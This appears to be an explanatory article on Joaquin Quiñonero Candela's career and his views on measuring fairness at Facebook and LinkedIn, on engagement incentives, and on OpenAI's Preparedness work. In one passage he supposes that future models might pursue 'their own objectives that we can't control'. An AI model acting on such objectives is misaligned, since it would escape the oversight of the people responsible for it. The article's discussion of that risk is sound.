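# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela on responsible AI and frontier AI risk: his talks and interviews

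## Who is Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and where has he stated his views?

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a Spanish machine-learning researcher and engineering manager who has worked for Microsoft, Facebook, LinkedIn and OpenAI. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by engineers. At Facebook he built the group that spread machine learning through the company's products. From 2018 he worked there on responsible AI, the industry's term for companies' work to find and reduce harm from their AI products. This work covers fairness, privacy, robustness, transparency and accountability. In 2024 he moved to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and came to lead Preparedness, the team that tests the company's models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

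His statements are interesting because of the order in which he held these jobs. He helped build systems that critics later blamed for spreading falsehood and hatred, then worked on making them less harmful, and then assessed the dangers of a quite different kind of AI. He usually worked for the company whose work he was discussing, so readers need to distinguish his own words from his employers' positions and from journalists' conclusions.

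### Career

Most of the dates below come from Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a copy of his own professional profile that the talent-search site made in about May 2026. The copy is unreliable in places. For example, its headline calls him a CEO, but his job history lists no such post. Two biographies closer to him confirm the main steps of his career. AI Commons' *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, written in the first person while he was at LinkedIn, also gives September 2021 as the end of his time at Facebook. The speaker's biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), the record of an online recruiting event, confirms his main posts at OpenAI up to July 2025.

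| Period | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 – May 2012 | Microsoft | Applied researcher; from 2011 head of click prediction for Bing's search ads |
| May 2012 – February 2014 | Facebook | Engineering manager, machine learning for ads |
| February 2014 – April 2018 | Facebook | Director, Applied Machine Learning |
| April 2018 – November 2019 | Facebook | Director, Society and AI Lab |
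| November 2019 – September 2021 | Facebook | Distinguished Technical Lead for Responsible AI |
| February 2022 – March 2024 | LinkedIn | Technical Fellow for AI |
| March 2024 – about July 2024 | OpenAI | Safety systems team, human-AI interaction |
| About July 2024 – spring 2025 | OpenAI | Head of Preparedness (start date in dispute) |
| Spring 2025 – June 2025 | OpenAI | Intern on the health team |
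| June 2025 – February 2026 | OpenAI | Head of Recruiting |
| From February 2026 | OpenAI | Member of technical staff |

The last row rests on the Stackforce copy alone. As of December 2026 it is his last known post.

He came to AI through telecommunications. To undo interference in phone signals, he had to model how they bounce off a building's walls as an engineering student in Spain, and the professor who taught this was one of the country's neural-network pioneers. He began his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and finished it at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. It was on Bayesian inference, a way of reasoning from data that tracks how uncertain each conclusion is. He then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. When the search engine Bing launched in 2009, he began working on its advertising, and he became a manager that summer.

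In March 2012 he visited a friend at Facebook and watched a single engineer make a major change to the website, which would have meant red tape at Microsoft. He signed an offer within a week, according to Karen Hao's profile of him in MIT Technology Review, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). His ads team cut the time it took to build, train and test a new model from six to eight weeks down to one. The team behind the news feed, which shows each user a stream of posts, wanted the same methods.

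Early in 2014 Facebook put him in charge of Applied Machine Learning, the group that turned research into products. Its platform, FBLearner Flow, let engineers with little AI experience train and launch a model within days. By mid-2016, Hao reported, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it, and they had trained over a million models. When the group was new, Quiñonero Candela told Fortune, "We're trying to build more than 1.5 billion AI agents", one for each person using a Facebook product. The article was about choosing content for each user, so these "agents" had little in common with the 2020s software agents that carry out tasks on their own.

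Quiñonero Candela turned to the harms of AI in April 2018, when he set up the Society and AI Lab after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The lab merged with a privacy team to form Responsible AI. Hao dates the merger to 2020, although Quiñonero Candela's Responsible AI title dates from November 2019. His work at LinkedIn still included fairness.

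Accounts differ on when he took over Preparedness, which affects how much of the team's work one can credit to him. The Stackforce copy lists him as head of the team from March 2024 and shows no earlier job at OpenAI. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, puts the change in July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned the previous head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry. SiliconANGLE (2025) also dates Mądry's move to mid-2024, and says Quiñonero Candela then shared oversight of the work with another executive, Lilian Weng. His own account at the OpenAI event fits the press reports better, since he said he first joined a "tiny team" on human-AI interaction and was later asked to help with Preparedness.

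He probably joined OpenAI in March 2024, and the profile probably lists two jobs under one title. In July 2025 he estimated that he had been there for less than a year and a half, which is consistent with that start date. If the profile does combine two jobs, he led Preparedness for about nine months rather than thirteen, and the team's work before July 2024 was done under his predecessor. That work includes the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require).

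The end date of the job is also unclear. He spoke of "wrapping up" at Preparedness late in 2024, and his internship began about three weeks before he announced it in mid-April 2025. According to his profile, he also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI staff committee that reviews safety evidence and advises on deployment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that by that April, Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months.

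He spent the internship testing how well models answer realistic health questions, and he got the recruiting job after a dinner with OpenAI's chief people officer. OpenAI was still advertising for a head of Preparedness in December 2025. It later hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Anything Quiñonero Candela has said about catastrophic risk since spring 2025 is the view of a former head of Preparedness.

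### Advisory posts

From August 2018 to February 2022 he sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, which is concerned with AI's effects on society. Its directors then included people from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union. A statement beside his biography on the Partnership's site called for a deeper understanding of AI's risks, citing as examples judges, doctors and recruiters who rely on AI for "consequential decisions". As head of recruiting in 2025, he told the OpenAI audience that AI would not replace recruiters and that humans would make the decisions. He also hoped that AI tools for interview notes would make the process fairer.

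He was also a non-resident senior fellow in the Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center from December 2021 to June 2023, mostly while he was at LinkedIn.

His post on Spain's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council was the closest he came to government. The Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Orden ETD/670/2020* (2020) created the council in July 2020 to advise the economy ministry on AI policy and propose changes to the national AI strategy. Its remit included AI's effects on work, fundamental rights and discrimination. Members served renewable two-year terms without pay, met in full session at least twice a year, and wrote reports that did not bind the government. The order barred them from working for the ministry but not for technology companies, although a member could lose the seat if new circumstances compromised their independence.

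According to *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020), a notice from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, the council began with 18 Spanish experts under the economy minister, Nadia Calviño. Quiñonero Candela's profile lists him as a member from July 2020, while he was still at Facebook, until March 2024, which implies at least one renewal. His membership shows which policy questions he was close to, but not what he advised. This account of his views relies on statements he made in English.

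### Ranking, unequal errors and catastrophic misuse

His early work at Microsoft and Facebook was on predicting whether people would click on ads. The models learn from a log in which each line records one occasion when somebody saw an ad, with the information the system had about the person, what the ad was for, and whether the person clicked. A model's predictions are poor at first. A program repeatedly compares them with what people did, over a very large number of lines, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The trained model can then estimate the probability of a click for a new pairing of person and ad, say 0.03 for one ad and 0.01 for another. The system favours the ad with the higher probability, usually after taking into account what each advertiser has offered to pay.

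Hao gives the example of ads for yoga leggings. If women in the log clicked on those ads more often than men, the model will show women more of them. With enough data, it can target much narrower groups, such as women between 25 and 34 who liked pages about yoga. The same method can order a news feed by predicting likes and shares instead of ad clicks, so someone who likes dogs sees friends' dog posts nearer the top.

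The model's target is engagement, meaning how much people use a platform, measured by clicks, likes, comments, shares and visits. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a post is true or does anyone good. The model also shapes its own training data, since people can only click on what it shows them, and those clicks are used in the next round of training. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that Facebook first tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it lowered engagement too much.

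A system like this can do harm by treating groups of people differently. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such differences are acceptable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a speech-recognition model gets 98 percent of words right for speakers with one accent, who supply four-fifths of the test recordings, and 90 percent for everyone else. Its overall score is 96.4 percent, but the error rate is five times as high for the second group. An engineer can find the gap by scoring each group separately, which is the idea behind Facebook's internal tool Fairness Flow. Deciding whether the gap is unfair is harder, because fairness could require equal accuracy for every accent or only a minimum for each, and a model can meet one standard and fail the other. A model can also be unfair when its predictions are accurate. For example, an ad model could predict clicks correctly and still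 show job or housing ads to white users and not to minorities.

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, through misuse or loss of human control. At the OpenAI event, Quiñonero Candela described the dangers that Preparedness studied. Someone might use AI to create a new kind of biological weapon or to break into a system with a sophisticated cyberattack. "Even worse", he said, models might come to have "their own objectives that we can't control".

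A model's average performance is a poor measure of misuse risk. A biology model that gives a million people harmless answers and one poisoner a working recipe still scores well on average. The harm in misuse comes from *correct* answers, while the speakers with the second accent are harmed by wrong ones, so improving the model helps those speakers but may make misuse worse. There are also no records of past AI-made pandemics to learn from, so testers have to give the model tasks and infer from the results what a malicious user could do with it. Quiñonero Candela said he loved the Preparedness team's "very quantitative and scientific approach", which he contrasted with "vibe-based discussions". A fairness engineer could describe their work in similar terms, but would have very different evidence to work with.

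### The public record

His statements span about ten years and several kinds of source, which aren't equally good evidence of his views. A conference talk is dated and shows the case he chose to make, usually as his company's representative, but it seldom shows how he answers objections. On 23 March 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, he kept a speaking slot on AI, ethics and privacy. The wording of that talk depends on his memory; he later told Hao that he opened with "I've just had the hardest five days in my tenure at Facebook". Podcasts give him room to reason aloud and are a better guide to why he held a view, though a friendly host may not ask awkward questions.

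The early press coverage is useful mainly as a baseline. Harvard Business Review's *Inside Facebook's AI Workshop* (2017) describes him in a small conference room at Facebook's headquarters, trying to explain AI to a layperson. This was eight months before the scandal, and the article's theme was machine learning as "a platform for the platform".

Hao's profile is the most probing source, but it also needs the most careful reading. It began with an invitation from Ari Entin, Facebook's AI communications director, in the spring of 2020. Hao then spoke with Quiñonero Candela over many hours. Entin sat in on the calls, so the quotations are good evidence of what Quiñonero Candela was willing to say in front of a press officer. When Hao raised misinformation and hate speech, the two men dropped the subject or steered her back to bias. His silence on those topics may reflect company policy as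 much as his own opinion. Hao also drew on current and former employees, many of them anonymous, and the judgment that his team's work was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation and polarization is her own. Facebook disputed her account of why it pursued work on bias.

His co-authored papers describe methods and results in more detail than any interview, but they don't show which sentences are his, and a company paper may leave out what the company would rather not publish. His LinkedIn posts are short and certainly his, but nobody questions him in them. In an April 2025 post that began "I'm an intern!", he said he had last contributed code 11 years earlier.

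Three months later, at the OpenAI event, he said he had not touched code for 15 years, and he rounded his nine years at Facebook up to ten. Such slips are ordinary in live conversation, but they make written sources preferable for dates. Another reason for caution is that a colleague interviewed him before an audience of about 11,000, many of whom hoped for a job at the company. The published transcript also has obvious errors, such as "ChildGPT" for ChatGPT. The interview is still the fullest first-hand account of his path through OpenAI, and it includes one of his clearer statements of principle. He recalled a workshop on responsible AI in 2018 or 2019 where someone asked the cellist Yo-Yo Ma what it would take for him to trust an AI. Ma answered that he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were. Quiñonero Candela said the remark had stuck with him, and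 he concluded from it that anyone who wants beneficial AI should focus on the humans who make it.

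## How did he propose to measure fairness in products used by billions?

"I hate averages and aggregated metrics", Quiñonero Candela said in Gradient Dissent's *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a podcast interview from October 2020. In his experience, engineers usually decided whether to launch a model by looking at one score for all users together. He wanted them to split the score by gender, age and location, find the sizeable group for which the model did worst, and ask whether they would still launch it. He didn't think engineers should decide on their own whether a gap between groups was unfair.

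### Fairness Flow

Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist, brought an early version of Fairness Flow when she joined his new lab in 2018. That May she presented it at F8, Facebook's developer conference. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, Facebook first tried the tool on its algorithm for recommending jobs. The company checked the training data and the quality of recommendations for men, women, and people over and under 40, but didn't say whether it had found any bias. Hao reported that by that autumn the company had thousands of models in use and had measured almost none of them for bias.

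An engineer using Fairness Flow first chooses the groups to compare, such as age bands, genders or speakers of different dialects. Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) describes the next steps. The engineer gives the tool a set of cases, with the model's prediction for each, the correct answer, and the person's group. The tool sorts the cases by group and computes the same measures for each. It counts the examples, since a model can't learn much about people who barely appear in its data. It also measures how often the model is right, and whether its predictions are systematically too high or too low for any group. The tool reports the statistical confidence of its results, because a gap in a small sample may be due to chance.

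The engineer also has to pick a definition of fairness. The tool's guidelines listed four, including the two already described for accents (equal accuracy, and a minimum accuracy for each). In the podcast, Quiñonero Candela called similar ideas "equality" and "minimum quality of service". He added "equity", which involves asking whether a group deserves special consideration, for instance because of past injustice.

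Then the team decides whether a gap needs action. The model may have seen too few examples from one group, or it may lack information that matters for that group, and engineers can often fix these problems. But a gap can also reflect a real difference in how groups behave, and Fairness Flow can't be used to tell these causes apart. Facebook called it a diagnostic tool and said that resolving a fairness concern would also require ethicists, other stakeholders and research into the specific product.

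All of this was largely optional in early 2021. Hao found that the teams behind the news feed, ads and other products did not have to test their models for fairness, and that nobody enforced the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use. In a post 20 days after her article, Facebook confirmed that use of the tool was "currently optional", but said it encouraged teams to use it and aimed to require comprehensive assessments over time. Yet almost two years earlier, Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019) had described the company as already building fairness practices "into every step of product development". Some outside experts considered the tool inadequate, according to the headline of VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*.

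### The Indian election

Quiñonero Candela said "Fairness is a process" in a keynote at that conference on 1 May 2019, according to Synced's *AI @Facebook F8* (2019). He wanted Facebook to raise the hard questions systematically, resolve them through a set procedure and keep a record of the decisions. In its summary of the talk, Facebook (2019) applied this to every step, from deciding what counts as a correct answer to acting on the model's predictions. He didn't expect engineers to get everything right in advance. Simonite (2019) reported from the conference that he said of AI's unpredictable consequences, "It's just impossible to foresee".

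His example was the general election in India, which had almost a billion eligible voters. Facebook couldn't hire enough people to review more than a small part of what Indians were posting, so it used a model called the civic content classifier to predict whether a post dealt with a social or political issue. The posts most likely to do so went to human reviewers first. If the model worked badly in some language, its speakers would get less protection from lies about the candidates or the date of the vote.

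He said on the podcast that the divisions that mattered most in Indian politics were caste and religion, but Facebook had no data on either, and he thought it dangerous for a company to hold such data. The team used region and language as substitutes, covering roughly the 15 largest languages. It checked that each combination of region and language had enough training examples, and that the people labelling them weren't making more mistakes for some combinations than for others.

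The next check was calibration, which means that a model's scores match real frequencies. In every language, about 60 percent of the posts that the model scores at 0.6 should need review. A language under heavier attack will have more high-scoring posts and will rightly get more of the reviewers' time. Calibration prevents a language from getting extra reviewers only because the model overestimates its risk.

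This was fairness as equality. Under equity, Facebook might have given more protection to communities that had suffered more manipulation in the past. He said that engineers like him "should be asking, but not answering" such questions, and should take them to local staff, policy experts and people outside the company. His host, Lukas Biewald, said that even someone who favours extra help for a group will struggle to say exactly how much, and a model needs a number. Quiñonero Candela agreed entirely, and said this was why equity was the hardest of the three. He pointed to Facebook's new external oversight board as a beginning, but he had no general method for turning public deliberation into a setting in a model.

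### The cost of each mistake

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, March 2021) gave a fuller version of the method. Quiñonero Candela was one of its 16 authors, all writing for Facebook. The paper divides fairness questions into three levels. At the product level, people ask whether a product's goals are fair and whose interests should come first. At the policy level, they ask whether its rules are fair, for example whether a ban on bullying covers the kinds of abuse that a minority suffers. At the implementation level, they ask whether models and human reviewers apply those rules as intended. Most of the paper's mathematics deals with this third level.

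The method weighs false positives, or false alarms, such as the removal of a harmless post, against false negatives, or misses. Bakalar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a doctor who must decide which patients to treat for a possible cancer. After consulting others, the doctor judges that a missed cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer, and count the harm of one unnecessary treatment as 1. The expected harm is then 1 − *p* with treatment and 4*p* without it. Treatment is better when 4*p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 20 percent. In general, if a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + *c*).

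The formula doesn't include the overall cancer rate in the patient's group. In the example, 26 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men have cancer, but the best cut-off is 20 percent for both. With that cut-off, the doctor misses 2 of the 9 cancers among the women and 3 of the 7 among the men. To correct this apparent unfairness to the men by equalising the miss rates, the doctor would have to treat men whose risk is too low to justify it or withhold the drug from women who need it. That would leave at least one group worse off and neither better off.

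On a social network the two errors often hurt different people, since hiding a legitimate post hurts its author and showing spam hurts readers. If a platform decides that hiding a legitimate post is ten times as bad as showing spam, *c* is 0.1 and the cut-off is about 91 percent. Synced's report of the 2019 keynote describes an early form of this idea, in which the threshold for flagging misinformation depended on how harmful that type of misinformation might be.

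The fairness rule follows from the formula. If each kind of error is equally bad whichever group it affects, the cut-off should be the same real probability for every group. An engineer can test an existing system by estimating, for each group, what share of the posts that only just qualified for removal really broke the rules. The formula can also be used to work out from existing cut-offs how errors are being weighed. A doctor who treats women from a 25 percent risk upwards, and men from a risk of one in six, is acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as a false alarm for women and five times as bad for men. If nobody intended that difference, it indicates a mistake.

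Computer scientists have often preferred to equalise error rates across groups. Bakalar and colleagues object that these rates depend heavily on easy cases. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if the filter treats its borderline posts harshly, because no filter would remove a birthday greeting. Harassers could also game such a standard by flooding the site with abuse that is easy to catch. This would lower their group's miss rate, and a system designed to keep miss rates equal would then have to go easier on their other posts.

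The human reviewers need checking too, because models learn from their decisions. An expert relabels a sample of posts. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, then uses the reviewers' false alarms and misses to estimate how hard a group's posts are to judge and how much evidence of a violation the reviewers require before they act. If reviewers require less evidence against one group, they are holding it to a stricter standard. The method assumes that the evidence for good and bad posts follows two bell curves of equal width, so it gives wrong estimates when there is also a distinct class of ambiguous posts.

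The mathematics leaves the most contentious decisions to people, who have to define bullying, choose which groups to compare, and decide how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one bullying post left up. If they decide that an error harms one group more than another, the groups should have different cut-offs. The method shows which choice a system reflects in practice, but the paper's examples are hypothetical and it reports no measurements from a Facebook product.

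### Equal flags or equal standards?

Suppose two groups of users each post 1,000 items, and 100 of group A's items and 50 of group B's are false. (All the numbers here are invented.) A model catches 80 percent of the false items in each group and flags no true ones. It therefore flags 80 items from group A and 40 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
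| False items | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 40 |
| False items missed | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged if the totals must match | 40 | 40 |
| False items then missed | 60 | 10 |

The model catches false items at the same rate in both groups and never flags a true one, though group A can still complain that its items are flagged twice as often. Cutting group A's flags to 40 to match group B's would leave 60 of group A's 100 false items unflagged. Raising group B's flags to 80 would mean flagging at least 30 true items, because group B has only 50 false ones. Accuracy is also misleading here. The model is right about 98 percent of group A's items and 99 percent of group B's, but the gap exists only because group A posts more false items for it to miss.

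Hao reported a dispute at Facebook over this choice. According to a case study in the Responsible AI team's documentation for Fairness Flow, if conservatives were posting a greater share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a misinformation model should flag a greater share of their posts. The same applied to liberals. By that standard, the team would have accepted the 80 and 40 flags in the invented example. Members of Facebook's policy team, led by vice president Joel Kaplan, instead took fairness to mean that a model shouldn't affect conservatives more than liberals, and by Hao's account they stopped models that did.

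One of these models detected medical misinformation. A former researcher told Hao that it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but that policy staff blocked it until the researchers removed the difference in its effects. The researcher said the changed model would have "literally no impact on the actual problem". This account comes from a single anonymous source. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behaviour and said that other cases reported in newspapers were individual instances that had been mischaracterised. He declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

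Hao's magazine later corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow himself. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted the tool. Hao worried that engineers who chose the policy team's definition could go on to use Fairness Flow to make the same mistake systematically. Her article has no comment from Quiñonero Candela on the blocked model, but *Fairness On The Ground*, which lists him as an author, rejects the policy team's standard for content moderation. It argues that removing an equal fraction of every group's posts, regardless of how much bullying they contain, is "not a viable approach".

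The team's guidance has a weakness, because it works only if somebody can say which items are false. Before his 2019 keynote, Quiñonero Candela told a reporter that "often there is not common agreement" on this, according to ThePrint's *Facebook wants AI to screen content, but fairness issues remain*. If the people labelling posts lean to one side, perhaps only 70 of the 100 items labelled false in group A are really false, and a model trained on those labels will repeat the mistake. This risk justifies examining closely any model that affects one party more, but it doesn't justify demanding equal totals, which would require the same cut whether the labels were biased or correct. Comparing the reviewers' labels with an expert's is a better test, although the expert only applies Facebook's written rules and can't show whether the rules themselves favour one side.

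### Equal treatment at LinkedIn

At LinkedIn he dealt with the choice between equality and equity by making different people responsible for each. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) summarize their framework as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". They imagine a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20 percent of the people qualified for the job, a model that treats everyone equally will return roughly that mix. LinkedIn could still address the imbalance through the product's design, for example with a message suggesting that the recruiter broaden the search. The engineers building the model shouldn't make that decision alone, since they can't be expected to know enough about how people use the product.

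When a model allocates something scarce, such as a place in a list of recommended people, the paper's formal criterion is predictive parity. This is written Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, where Ŷ is the model's score, A is the person's group and Y is the actual outcome. It means that once you know the score, knowing the group doesn't help you predict the outcome. For people who are only viewing recommendations, the criterion is a minimum standard of quality. Predictive parity is close to the calibration he had described for India. Because a ranked list depends on the whole range of scores, it is also stricter than the Facebook paper's test, which covers only posts near a single cut-off.

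The case study was People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one on the screen. Women went on to make more connections than men with the same score, so the model was scoring women too low. LinkedIn's rules required the team to look for the cause first and then try remedies that didn't use gender.

| Remedy | Remaining gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
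| Add general member data | 13.1% |
| Add data chosen by the better of two automatic methods | 10.7% |
| Give the model each person's gender | 2.8% |
| Adjust the finished scores by gender | 0% |

Only the remedies that used gender made much difference. The team therefore adjusted the scores so that a given score meant the same chance of success for a man and a woman. In a live test with users, the adjusted model reduced the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2 percent. On the podcast, he had already warned against assuming that a model is fair because it isn't given gender. Other data often reveals gender, and a gap in a CV may mean something different for a woman who has had a child.

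Showing more women could also have exposed them to more harassment, so the team measured how women responded to the extra contact. Women accepted 23.4 percent of connection requests, up from 20.3 percent, and replied to slightly fewer messages. Reports of unwanted requests fell from 4.7 to 4.6 per 100,000, a change too small to prove much without a margin of error. The team acknowledged that the comparison was rough, since the same woman could appear under both versions of the model.

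Under this framework, people from a group that has rarely used LinkedIn may get low scores because the model has little evidence of their success, and predictive parity can leave those scores low. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call accepting this risk "a conscious choice", arguing that the model at least doesn't add to existing inequality. They suggest using a small share of sessions, perhaps 5 percent, to show people who may be qualified but have too little data. They left the details of the product equity strategy to future work, so the published results test only the first half of the equation.

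### What comparing groups cannot show

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each. Facebook's researchers conceded that they had sometimes lacked the data for an analysis. LinkedIn's case study covered only men and women, and race has proved much harder to determine. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes LinkedIn's work after he left, the company knows the race or ethnicity of about 6 percent of its American members. Those members volunteered the information in a survey, so they may not resemble the rest. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it could identify the direction of a bias but had trouble measuring its size.

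A feed may also depend on several models, each trained partly on behaviour that the others have influenced. Bakalar and colleagues warn that testing models individually can miss problems that arise only when they interact.

More data wouldn't help detect harm that affects everyone equally. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the non-profit Ranking Digital Rights, asked Hao whether Facebook thought it fair to recommend extremist groups to people. "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?" she said. A system that recommended such pages to every group of users at the same rate would show no gap. Detecting the harm would require measuring how bad the recommendations were in absolute terms, which is closer to what OpenAI's capability tests later did for dangerous skills. Hao argued more broadly that work on bias had displaced work on misinformation.

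*Fairness On The Ground* does address Biddle's question. It notes that face recognition raises ethical problems even when it is accurate for many groups, and treats a product's purpose as a fairness issue in its own right. Engineers can't fix a faulty purpose by adjusting a model. The remedy may be to rethink the product's goals and move resources, which the paper assigns to the product's leadership.

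## Did he think responsible AI conflicts with business goals?

Quiñonero Candela said that responsible AI seldom conflicts with business goals. In the profile that Stackforce copied, he called responsible AI at Facebook "no zero-sum game" and wrote that making AI more trustworthy "almost always" improves the product for both users and the company. He was thinking of bias, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and security. The entry is in the present tense, so he probably wrote it between 2019 and 2021, when he was Facebook's technical lead for responsible AI.

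LinkedIn's public position was similar. EqualAI, a non-profit that works on bias in AI, asks in the subtitle of its podcast episode *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (LinkedIn)* whether companies can meet business goals and attain responsible AI. The subtitle includes the answer, "we can and must", but those are the podcast's words and not necessarily his. According to VentureBeat, his colleague Ya Xu told a conference in 2022 that LinkedIn "can't afford to not do AI responsibly" because it aimed to provide economic opportunities for every member.

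His work at LinkedIn is a good example of what he meant. When engineers corrected a model that had been scoring women too low, clicks and other actions on the recommended profiles rose by 2 percent. Similarly, a speech recogniser that learns to understand more accents makes fewer mistakes, which should win customers.

The claim is less convincing when a harmful model is working as intended. If a model correctly predicts that someone will share an infuriating falsehood, better predictions will spread more falsehoods, and the company will profit from the extra activity. "Almost always" allows for such exceptions, but at Facebook the exception may have been the news feed, the company's central product. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who worked with Facebook on misinformation in images and video, told Hao, "When you're in the business of maximizing engagement, you're not interested in truth."

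### The Society and AI Lab

Quiñonero Candela considered cancelling his March 2018 talk, which came days after the Cambridge Analytica revelations. He discussed it with his communications director and went ahead. "If there's criticism, I'll accept it," he remembered telling the audience.

The scandal shook him partly because he had believed in the company. He grew up in Morocco, where he saw the suppression of free speech, and he joined Facebook around the time of the Arab Spring, when experts were praising social media for helping protesters organise. "There's no boundary between Facebook and me," he told Hao. By her account, he asked himself what staying would mean for his integrity and decided he could do more good by helping to turn the company around than by leaving.

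Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked him to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The Society and AI Lab began in April with five people from different parts of the company. To prepare, Quiñonero Candela read research on fairness and books on ethical engineering and the history of technology, and talked to civil rights experts and moral philosophers.

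At first the lab considered other problems besides bias. A former leader in Facebook's AI organisation told Hao about one proposal to reduce polarization. Software that detects opinion in text would have identified comments expressing extreme views, and Facebook would have hidden them unless a user chose to see them. The lab also planned to write guidelines for product teams, and hoped eventually to evaluate Facebook's AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines.

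The lab never got that power, which would have put his claim to a real test because the lab could have blocked a profitable model. Former employees said it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't directly help Facebook grow, and many of the lab's ideas were never put into practice. In his profile, he later described the lab's work as dealing with bias, making systems more reliable and exploring more inclusive products, but didn't mention misinformation or polarization.

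### The meeting that put bias first

The lab's position at Facebook changed after 29 August 2018. With the midterm elections approaching, President Trump and other Republicans were accusing Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservatives, and a tweet from Trump spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. On 20 September Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to hear everything Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from content-moderation models. By the end of the meeting, bias was the lab's top priority.

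The team then received more money and staff. Rachad Alao, who joined as engineering director in April 2019, told Hao that the leadership had been "very, very pushy about making sure we scale this aggressively".

In Hao's interpretation, Zuckerberg was afraid of losing conservative users and of provoking a Republican government into regulating Facebook. Work on bias gave him an answer to the accusation. The company also had another reason to do this work, since Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon. A few months later, the US housing department alleged that Facebook's algorithms were inferring characteristics such as race and using them to decide who saw housing ads.

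Facebook denied that it had pursued this work to protect growth or because it expected regulation. A spokesperson said the company had created the team because "it was the right thing to do". That explains why Facebook started the team in April, but Hao mainly tries to explain why the team concentrated on bias after September. Facebook could have founded the team on principle and still funded it only once its work became useful. The company didn't let Hao interview Zuckerberg, so she inferred his motives from the timing and from what other people told her.

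Preventing illegal discrimination in housing ads was worth doing, whatever the motive. It also fits Quiñonero Candela's claim well, since it protected users and reduced the company's legal risk. But the episode suggests that his team got resources when responsible AI and the company's interests coincided. Cases in which they didn't coincide are a harder test of his claim.

### What happened to work that cost engagement

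Facebook discarded new models that lowered engagement too much, which favoured safety work that did not affect engagement. According to Hao, even models meant to catch posts that broke Facebook's rules, such as hate speech, had to pass the same test as models for ranking posts. After a model launched, news feed engineers received alerts every few days when a measure such as likes was down, and had to work out why. Pay incentives also depended on engagement and growth.

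Under the rule, a model failed only if it reduced engagement "too much". Hao gives no figure for the limit, but she describes several proposals that had very different outcomes.

| Proposal | Expected effect on engagement | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which users might livestream a suicide | Negligible | Leaders pushed it heavily |
| Recommend a more diverse range of groups, to reduce polarization | A loss; its authors called some of their ideas "antigrowth" | Most of the proposals in the same document went no further |
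| Show less depressing material to users who seemed vulnerable | A likely loss | Leaders hesitated |

The idea about groups came from a task force that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up in 2017. The task force found a correlation between maximizing engagement and political polarization, and concluded that reducing polarization would lower engagement. The Wall Street Journal reported on the task force's document, and Facebook disputed the newspaper's account.

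The evidence for the other two cases comes largely from one former AI researcher, whom Hao does not name. He called the suicide project "more of a PR stunt" because he thought the prediction was nearly impossible. Facebook replied that the team had since identified users at risk and increased welfare checks, but it published no data on accuracy. A spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal about vulnerable users.

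If the account of the engagement test is right, it may also help explain why Quiñonero Candela's claim seemed true from inside the company. Suppose engineers build ten models to reduce harm. Six leave engagement unchanged or raise it, and four reduce it sharply. The test removes those four, so anyone who looks only at the models in use will find six cases where safety and business goals agree and none where they conflict. His "almost always" may have been more accurate for the projects that passed the test than for all the projects people proposed.

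Zuckerberg publicly accepted that engagement could be harmful. In a November 2018 note, he published a chart in which posts received more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed to reverse this pattern by training models to recognise such "borderline" posts so that Facebook could show them to fewer people. This is some evidence against Hao's view that growth drove all the company's choices, since the plan meant reducing engagement with some of its most engaging posts.

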